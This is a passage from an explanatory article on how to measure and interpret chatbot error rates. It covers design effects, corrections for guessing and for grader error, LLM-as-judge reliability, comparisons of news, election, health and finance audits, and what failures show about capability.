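Now suppose that the group got its 500 answers by asking 50 questions ten times each. It still has 70 errors and a rate of 14%, but the interval of 11% to 17% is no longer right. If the assistant gets a question wrong the first time, it will probably get it wrong again, so the later answers add less information than answers to new questions would. The design effect measures the loss:

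$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same question. If $\rho$ is 0, answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and the group has 500 separate observations. If $\rho$ is 1, the ten answers to each question are either all right or all wrong, and the group has only 50 separate observations.

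*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation by having 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. If the correlation is 0.7, the consumer group's design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so its 500 answers give about as much information as 68 independent ones. The interval becomes wider by a factor of 2.7, the square root of 7.3, and runs from about 6% to 22%. That range includes the company's 7%, so the group can no longer say that the advertisement is wrong.

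Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the median model in the programming test by only 14%, because models solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never. Once the intervals accounted for repetition, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to separate. They recommend asking each question two or three times, which is enough to estimate how much the answers vary, and using the rest of the budget for new questions. Their figures come from programming problems run at a single low temperature, and tax advice could well have a lower $\rho$.

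The wide interval is the right one for tax questions in general. If the group cared only about those 50 questions, perhaps because customers asked them most, the choice of questions would add no uncertainty and the interval would be about 12% to 16%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of questions that the set represents. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A press release that gives one percentage seldom makes clear which measure it uses.

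Different questions can be correlated too. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule. Correcting for this widened a naive interval from plus or minus 1.2 points to plus or minus 7.5. A tester who rewords each of 20 tax questions in 25 ways has 500 prompts but may have little more evidence than the 20 questions would give.

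### Correcting for guesses

The tax assistant is unlikely to hit on the right deduction by luck, but anyone can get half marks on a true-or-false test by tossing a coin. The usual correction is

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is the measured accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. An accuracy of 80% on a true-or-false test becomes (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 60%. A student who knew 60% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest would score 80% on average.

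Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to ChatGPT in *Unstable Intelligence*, a study led from Washington State University. They collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. An answer was right if it matched the article's findings. GPT-3.5 scored 76.5% in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini scored 80% in mid-2025. After the correction, those scores become 53% and 60%. The university's press release, *AI gets a D*, gives the figure as 60% for both years.

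Even 60% is probably too generous, because the correction assumes that guesses split evenly between "true" and "false", and ChatGPT leaned heavily towards "true". In 2025 it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. It could not have reached 80% overall unless at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, and GPT-5 mini did little better than that. The paper bases its 60% on Cohen's kappa, but kappa adjusts for how often each answer occurs, and with these figures it can't be higher than about 0.23.

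The chatbot wasn't necessarily wrong each time it disagreed with an article, because a published finding may be mistaken, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge. Both versions are also well behind the models of late 2026.

When asked about each hypothesis ten times in 2025, ChatGPT was right every time on 72.9% of them, wrong every time on 13.9%, and changed its answer on the other 13.2%. About half of the 27% with at least one wrong answer were therefore wrong every time, though the paper presents the whole 27% as evidence of inconsistency. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask a question several times to detect unreliable answers. This would expose the answers that change, but on the 13.9% a manager would get the same wrong answer each time and might trust it more as a result.

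### Correcting for the graders' mistakes

So far the consumer group has assumed that its graders were right about which 70 answers were wrong. To test them, it mixes in 100 answers that specialists have confirmed are wrong and 100 that they have confirmed are right. Suppose the graders catch 85 of the wrong answers and mistakenly flag 5 of the right ones. Their sensitivity is then 85%, and their specificity, the share of right answers that they pass, is 95%.

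Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For an error rate it is

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.14 - 0.05}{0.80} \approx 0.11$$

Counting answers shows why this works. If the true rate is 11.25%, about 56 of the 500 answers are wrong, and the graders catch 48 of them. They also flag 5% of the 444 correct answers, which adds 22 false alarms, for a total of 70 flagged answers. With these graders, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 25%, because false alarms outnumber missed errors, and too low when the true rate is above 25%.

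The correction adds uncertainty because the 85% and 95% come from only 100 answers each. Lee and colleagues' variance formula accounts for this and gives an interval of roughly 5% to 17%, even if all 500 questions were different. The company's 7% falls inside that range, but it needs the same correction. If the company's graders made errors at the same rates, its corrected rate would be 2.5%, and the gap between the two tests would be nearly 9 points instead of 7.

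*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to real data. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The researchers used these rates to correct its counts for 65,704 pairs. They had to assume that the model was equally accurate throughout the larger set, which may not hold if some pairs are harder to judge.

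It is hard to correct for a poor grader this way. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as graders of feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 96%, the correction's denominator is only 0.21, so a one-point change in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by nearly five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases.

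### How good are human graders?

People miss errors that look plausible. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. They often mixed up separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. As the material grew denser, they relied more on fluency and other surface cues, and missed well-written mistakes. The tasks and the scoring forms both changed between rounds, so it is unclear how much of this was due to difficulty.

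Testing reviewers with planted errors gives a firmer number. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 people with teaching experience the scores an AI system had given to teaching videos, after altering some by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew the system could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. Their agreement ratings distinguished an altered score from an unaltered one 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The raters were checking scores rather than chatbot answers, but people who review a model's grades do much the same job.

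Experts also disagree about what is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded five models' answers to 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.61. An error rate based on one physician's marks therefore depends partly on who that physician is.

### Models as graders

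Grading 500 tax answers twice might take two accountants a couple of weeks, while a language model can do it in minutes. Researchers therefore often have one model grade another's answers, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model's grades can match those of experts, but a model that grades one task well may grade another poorly.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared how Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 graded medical answers with how physicians had graded the same answers by the same rules. The table shows the best of the three models on each task.

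| Task | Best model's agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | 82% (Claude) | 77% |
| Emergency-department cases | 91% (Claude) | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 68% (Gemini) | 67% |
| NEJM published cases | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Management cases | 84% (Claude) | 95% |

A researcher who used one model to grade everything would have done worse than the table suggests. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. Gemini gave the same set of answers an average mark of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude gave 57%, so the choice of grader alone could change a published score by 17 points. Buckley and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on a few physician-graded cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the landmark cases rose from 46% to 61%.

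Agreement also depends on how detailed the judgment is. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had Claude Opus 4.5 and three experts compare pairs of software tests. The model picked the same overall winner as the experts in 39 of 40 cases, but agreed with them on only half of the judgments about plan quality. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.861 between its automated grader and a majority of three physicians, compared with an average of 0.810 for individual physicians. Some physicians' kappa was as low as 0.48 on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly. The paper warns against reading the grader's higher scores on such points as an advantage, because the standard was ambiguous.

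Many model graders are also too lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests answers about human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, but ChatGPT did not. Irrelevant features can sway graders as well. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including biases towards longer answers and appeals to authority, and found that even strong graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

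The evidence on whether models favour their own answers is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising clinicians, then had each model rank all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and all eight models showed the bias. Because this figure compares rankings of the same answer, a model that simply writes better answers won't score higher on it. The bias was slightly weaker when names were revealed, so hiding them doesn't remove it. The same criteria probably shape both what a model writes and how it grades.

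Buckley and colleagues, however, found no systematic self-preference on the four tasks they checked for it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found none after accounting for the quality of the work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) did find the bias, especially when a model recognised its own output, even with detailed marking rules, which perhaps leave less room for taste than ranking does. Models can also favour related models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 favoured answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points more than human labels and unrelated graders would justify. The consumer group would be wise to avoid a grader from the company whose model powers the tax assistant.

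Like repeated questions, several graders add less information than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence related to the first. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Dividing nine by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.391, gives about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs.

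Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on the main test set. If the consumer group has money left after one model has graded all 500 answers, it would probably learn more by paying an accountant to grade a random hundred of them without seeing the model's marks.

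## Why do tests of the same chatbots report different error rates?

Between early 2025 and late 2026, auditors published failure rates for popular chatbots that ranged from under 5% to 90%. Most of the spread comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure, though chance and grading mistakes explain some of it.

### The main audits of 2025 and 2026

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the biggest tests together with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation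 of fact from opinion, and found at least one "significant" issue in 45% of them.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Stanford University, reports much better results for news. The team tested six chatbots with web search from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day a language model wrote five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Of the chatbots' 12,600 answers, 1,497 (11.9%) were wrong, according to the team's own summary, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026). Four of the six chatbots were right more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rate, 4.4%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, had the highest, 31%.

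Tests of chatbots on US election questions have reported error rates from about 14% to 90%. In June 2026 ISD asked six models 15 voter questions for each of ten states, and judged 29% of the English answers inaccurate, outdated or incomplete. In October the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven products, including the AI summaries in Google's search results, with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, a result NPR later reported. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, based on 12,542 answers from four chatbots, reports that 90% of election answers were flawed.

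The figures for health and money are high too. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a *BMJ Open* study that graded 250 answers from five chatbots. *Artificial Authority* (2026), by Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advisers, reports that AI models made mistakes on 57% of financial questions. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) adds that the company asked 121 questions five times each, and that the 57% is an average over 17 current models.

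| Audit | Products and date | Answers graded | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Group | 5 chatbots, February 2025 | 250 | 50% "problematic" |
| EBU | 4 free chatbots, May–June 2025 | 2,709 | 45% with a significant issue |
| Suzgun and colleagues | 6 chatbots, February 2026 | 12,600 | 12% wrong |
| Forum AI | 4 chatbots, published May 2026 | 12,542 on all topics | 90% of election answers flawed |
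| ISD | 6 models, June 2026 | 900 in English | 29% inaccurate, outdated or incomplete |
| Randall, on Saturn | 17 models, published September 2026 | about 10,300 | 57% failed |
| Gardner | 7 products, October 2026 | a sample of voting answers | 13.9% wrong or outdated |

### Easy questions, hard questions and trick questions

The EBU's results varied widely from question to question. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The chatbots did worst on fast-moving and disputed stories. If the broadcasters had asked only about settled facts, they would have published a much smaller figure for the same four chatbots. Randall reports similar variation in the financial questions, with failure rates of 46% on the easiest ones,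 which needed no calculation, and 88% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules.

Error rates also depend on whether the chatbot is given answer options. A chatbot that has found nothing useful can still pick the right option out of five, and seeing the options may help it decide what to search for. On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested the effect by asking a day's questions both with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average, and by 11 to 13 points for the best chatbots. If the February scores had fallen by the average amount, the average error rate would have been about 28% instead of 12%.

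That is higher than the 20% of EBU answers that had significant accuracy problems, although the EBU's headline figure (45% in 2025) is nearly four times Stanford's (12% in 2026). The comparison is rough, because the Stanford questions asked for exact details from a single article and the EBU's 20% leaves out minor errors. But it is a good reason not to read the two headline figures as a measure of progress.

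Some auditors try to provoke failures. For the BMJ Open study, researchers wrote prompts meant to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. Of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. Straining the chatbots is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, since a patient who half believes a myth may well ask a leading question. But the researchers acknowledge that it may have overstated how common bad answers are.

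A smaller study of chatbot answers about a wrist injury, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, had milder results. Reviewers found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers and judged none of the answers potentially harmful. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The subject was less contentious and the models were newer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the questions.

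Trick questions produce many failures in some tests and few in others. Suzgun and colleagues took questions from four days of US and Canadian news and altered one detail in each, such as who had said something, so that the question contained a false assumption. Four leading chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions. On the altered ones, GPT-5 scored 19% and Grok 4, the best of them, scored 70%. ISD also built false or misleading claims into some of its questions, but no model endorsed those claims more than 4% of the time.

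The likely reason is that ISD used recurring claims, such as those about noncitizens voting, which fact-checkers have answered many times. A chatbot that searches for these claims finds the rebuttals, but no rebuttal exists yet for a small false detail that a tester has just added to that day's news.

The two teams also scored responses differently. ISD credited models for refuting the claim, whereas Stanford scored the final answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 flagged 59% but came first on final answers because its searches often turned up the true facts anyway.

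Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots on both hard and routine cases. From February 2026, its reporters asked chatbots about claims they were about to check, many of which involved fake or mislabelled images. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not report the total number of answers.

Full Fact published the first results of its new chatbot benchmark in October 2026, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood on the sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old figures as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied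 everywhere. Ten weeks of daily answers are very useful for judging consistency, but 22 questions are a small sample for estimating an error rate.

### One set of answers, several error rates

The EBU's journalists could mark each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. Of the 2,709 answers, 81% failed if any issue counts as a failure, 45% if only significant issues count, and 20% if only significant problems with accuracy count.

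Sourcing accounts for much of the difference between 45% and 20%. The journalists marked an answer down if the page it cited did not support its claims or if it gave no source, and 31% of answers had a significant sourcing problem. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. This is why Gemini's overall failure rate was 76% while no other chatbot's was above 37%. All four chatbots had similar error rates on accuracy, between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the overall figure of 45% would have been about 34%.

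A broadcaster has good reason to give sourcing so much weight, because a chatbot that attributes a false claim to it can damage its reputation. Readers may care less about a bad link under a true sentence, though it stops them from checking the claim. Gemini's 76% would have badly misled someone who wanted to know which chatbot got its facts right in mid-2025.

The two voting audits look further apart than they are. ISD's 29% covers every answer that fell short of accurate and complete. Here is the same set of 900 English answers under looser definitions:

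| What counts as a failure | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Anything short of accurate and complete | 29% | 261 |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 108 |
| Inaccurate, not merely outdated | 6% | 54 |

Gardner's 13.9% covers answers that were "outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact", which is close to the definition in the middle row. By that definition, the two audits' error rates are within two percentage points of each other, although the audits tested different products with different questions, four months apart.

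Both audits also report how many answers could mislead a voter, in similar words but by different rules. ISD's figure, 12%, is the sum of the outdated and inaccurate answers. Gardner's, 5.9%, counts only answers that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. By Gardner's rule, ISD's figure might well be higher than 12%. ISD graded another 16% of answers "ambiguous, hedging, or incomplete", a grade its coding guide reserves for answers that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

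Health researchers also have to choose how bad an answer must be to count as a failure. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* describes a study in which Draelos and colleagues rated 21.6% to 43.2% of answers to patients as problematic, depending on the chatbot, but only 5% to 13% as unsafe.

Auditors also have to decide how to count refusals. A chatbot that declines to answer can't send anyone to the wrong polling place, but the voter still doesn't know where to go. In the EBU's test, the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so this choice hardly affected the error rate. A count of false statements would miss more in Gardner's test, where 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error message or no answer at all, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

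### Free, paid and developer versions

In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The overall average was 57%, which implies that about ten of the 17 models were free. The average gives each model equal weight, however many people use it, so adding another weak free model would have raised it without any product getting worse. Anthropic made both the best model, the paid Claude Opus 5, which failed 39% of the time, and the worst, the free Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 82% of the time.

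Many auditors test chatbots through a developer interface, or API, rather than the website or app, because typing thousands of questions by hand takes too long. An API lets a program send questions directly to the model. The model may be the same one that the public uses, but parts of the product around it can be missing.

In the October voting audit, one in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version.

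Anthropic's objection that the results might have been different on the website is plausible. ISD, which queried five of its six models through developer interfaces, warns that these may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by 20 October the company had built official information about registration, deadlines and polling places into ChatGPT itself, which such a test could miss. But the nonprofit says it checked the website and found no difference. Unless its check was very small, that is the stronger evidence. Publishing the answers from both the developer interface and the website to the same questions, asked on the same day, would settle the matter.

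The dispute matters more for Claude's reputation than for the overall error rate. If the seven products contributed equal numbers of answers, leaving Claude out would lower that rate from 13.9% to about 11%.

Google and OpenAI made similar complaints about Full Fact's trial. Google said the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that when Google retested the claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". However, Full Fact first asked its questions before publishing its fact checks, and Google ran its retest later, when Gemini could have found those articles. One of the three Gemini models in the trial, 3.1 Pro, was also from Google's latest generation at the time, and it made several of the errors. OpenAI added that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, and said this was important for interpreting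 the results.

Web search can affect error rates more than any of these factors. When Suzgun and colleagues turned it off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. A model's training data can't include today's news, so an audit of news answers without search mostly measures how well the model guesses.

### Languages and dates

All six chatbots in the Stanford audit did worst in Hindi. They averaged 79.3% accuracy, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The models can read Hindi well enough, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same subject. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. The researchers sent all queries from servers in the United States, which may have made the problem worse.

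In one of these errors, a chatbot had to say what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article said 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that said 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. The test checked whether chatbots could find what a particular article reported, so this answer was wrong, but it may still be the more accurate figure.

Taking all the questions from one publisher can also affect the ranking. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and companies that respect those restrictions are at a disadvantage on questions written from its articles. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none.

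In ISD's audit, 45% of the Spanish answers and 29% of the English ones were not both accurate and complete. If only outdated or inaccurate answers count as failures, the rates drop to 18% and 12%. The gap between the languages shrinks from 16 points to 6, but under both definitions the Spanish failure rate is about 1.5 times the English rate.

Answers also go out of date, so the same answer can be correct in one test and wrong in a later one. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told one of the EBU's testers that Francis was pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death.

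Publication dates can be misleading. The researchers questioned the chatbots in February 2025, but BMJ Group didn't announce the health study until April 2026. By then, the companies had replaced most of the models.

The BBC is the only organisation here that has run the same test twice. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 and in 37% of 237 answers from mid-2025. Assuming the answers are independent, the fall is 14 points, give or take 8, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy.

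But the BBC had also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to free ones in the second. If the free versions were weaker, as they were in Saturn's test, the companies had improved their products by more than the figures show. The questions and some definitions also changed slightly, and the EBU treats the comparison only as a sign of the overall direction.

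Chatbots' rankings vary between tests too. Gemini did worst in the EBU's audit in mid-2025, best in the Stanford audit in February 2026, and second best in ISD's in June. GPT-5 trailed the other leading models in the Stanford audit, but its successor GPT-5.5 came first in ISD's, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete. Some of these changes reflect new versions of the chatbots. The rest come from differences between the tests, since the EBU penalised bad links heavily, while Stanford's main score ignored them.

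### "Wrong most of the time"

The headline on Randall's article about the Saturn study says that chatbots give wrong financial answers "most of the time". His first sentence uses a broader description, "incorrect or incomplete". Much further down, he explains that Saturn failed any answer that left out a required figure, rule, warning or deadline.

A rule like this turns a small rate of omissions into a large rate of failure. Suppose that a full answer needs ten items, and that a chatbot gets each of them right 92% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is

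$$0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$$

The chatbot would fail 57% of the time, the same as Saturn's average, even though its answers contained 92% of what the graders were looking for. Saturn's questions may not have had ten required items each, but the same arithmetic applies to any all-or-nothing standard.

According to Randall, 18.4% of the failures were answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. If each failed answer was counted in only one category, these two groups make up 55.5% of the failures, or about 32 of every 100 answers. Not counting them as failures would lower the failure rate to about 25%. Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures, or three to four of every 100 answers, and out-of-date guidance made up about one of every 100 answers.

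These omissions can still be expensive, since someone who never hears about a deadline may lose as much money as someone who gets the wrong date. Saturn therefore had good reason to set a strict standard for financial advice. But most readers would take "wrong" to mean that the chatbot said something false, and based on these figures, a minority of answers probably contained false statements.

Saturn and journalists both contributed to this problem. Saturn's web page says that the models "made mistakes 57% of the time" but does not mention the all-or-nothing rule. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) described the mistakes as inaccurate advice. Saturn had some interest in publishing a striking number, because its customers are advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for people's questions about money.

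Press coverage of the news audits also presented broad measures of problems as error rates. The EBU found a significant issue of some kind in 45% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran the headline *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reported the BBC's earlier 51% as the share of answers that "contained errors", although that figure also covered problems such as missing context. It then described Gemini's 76% as double Copilot's "error rate", even though the two were about equally accurate.

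Forum AI's 90% figure combined factual errors, which Bloomberg Government put at nearly 36%, with partisan bias and citations of foreign state media. But *voters are using ai to fact check*, in the newsletter anchorchange, said the chatbots people used to check facts were "getting it wrong nearly every time". Its writer disclosed that she was one of Forum AI's experts, so even someone close to a study can leave out what its figure measures when summarising it.

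BMJ Group's headline is better because it keeps the two grades, "somewhat" and "highly" problematic, in quotation marks. But it calls the questions "evidence based" without saying that the researchers had designed them to draw out bad advice, a detail that comes in the sixth paragraph. Adding "or incomplete" after "wrong" would have fixed most of the problem with Randall's headline.

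## What can a failure prove about what a chatbot is able to do?

Even a well-measured error rate describes only how often a chatbot went wrong on a particular set of questions. One wrong answer disproves the claim that a chatbot never errs, and repeated wrong answers to ordinary tax questions are good evidence that people shouldn't rely on it for tax advice. Critics often go further and conclude that the chatbot doesn't understand the subject, or that no system of its kind could do the task. It is much harder to show that a chatbot lacks an ability, because people and machines both fail at things they can do.

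A failure is strong evidence of inability only if a chatbot with the ability would probably have succeeded. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the tax assistant can or can't apply a certain two-step rule. After one failure, the probability that it can't is

$$P(\text{can't} \mid \text{fails}) = \frac{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{can't})}{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{can't}) + P(\text{fails} \mid \text{can})}$$

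Suppose there is a 50% chance that an assistant can't apply the rule, and that an assistant that can't apply it fails the question 95% of the time. If the question is clear, an assistant that can apply the rule fails only 5% of the time, so a failure raises the probability of inability from 50% to 95%. If the wording is so confusing that a capable assistant fails 40% of the time, a failure raises that probability to only 70%. Asking the confusing question again adds little evidence, because the wording will probably cause the same trouble each time.

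### GPT-3 and the grape juice

More than two years before they opened their corpus of errors, Marcus and Davis made one of the best-known arguments that a language model's failures show it lacks understanding. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests in August 2020. In most of the tests, GPT-3 had to continue a short story. In one, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, you have a bad cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

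*GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis's article in MIT Technology Review, gives six examples of GPT-3's failures. In one, a person drinks a mixture containing grape juice, which they can't smell, and dies. In another, a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit. Their argument depends more on the kind of mistake than on the number of mistakes. Marcus and Davis thought that anyone who knew what grape juice is would work out that the mixture is harmless. They concluded that GPT-3 had learned only which words tend to follow which. In their view, it wrote that the drinker died because sentences about death often follow sentences about drinking something you can't smell.

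Marcus and Davis (2020) also published every trial, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They graded 71 of the 157 results as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless", with good reason. They wrote the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that the game handled well, without recording how many. They ran most of the remaining prompts at two settings, so one difficult story could count as two failures. Few critics have been so open about their methods. But readers who saw only their article would not have known that GPT-3 succeeded about as often as it failed on questions chosen to be hard for it.

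Some of the grades are also debatable. In one story, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup with eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but it is surely less odd than drinking soup with eyeglasses.

Marcus and Davis expected defenders to reply that GPT-3 would succeed if asked differently, and they gave an example themselves. When they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered two options, GPT-3 picked "This is a safe mixture." They answered that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong argument that GPT-3 wasn't dependable, because someone deciding whether to drink a mixture has to rely on the first answer. It is a weaker argument about understanding, since the first prompt may not have made the task clear.

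### When a test demands something else

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance in people. For example, a student who knows the answer may misread the question. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), arguing that a difference in performance shows a difference in competence only if the test is fair to both sides. Researchers can make a test fairer by placing the machine's constraints on people or by giving the machine the advantages that people have.

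Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested this idea on language models in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). They compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or check whether the model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. The first method also requires the model to understand a question about grammar. Models did worse with the harder methods, and small models' scores dropped the most. A small model's low score may therefore partly reflect trouble with the test format.

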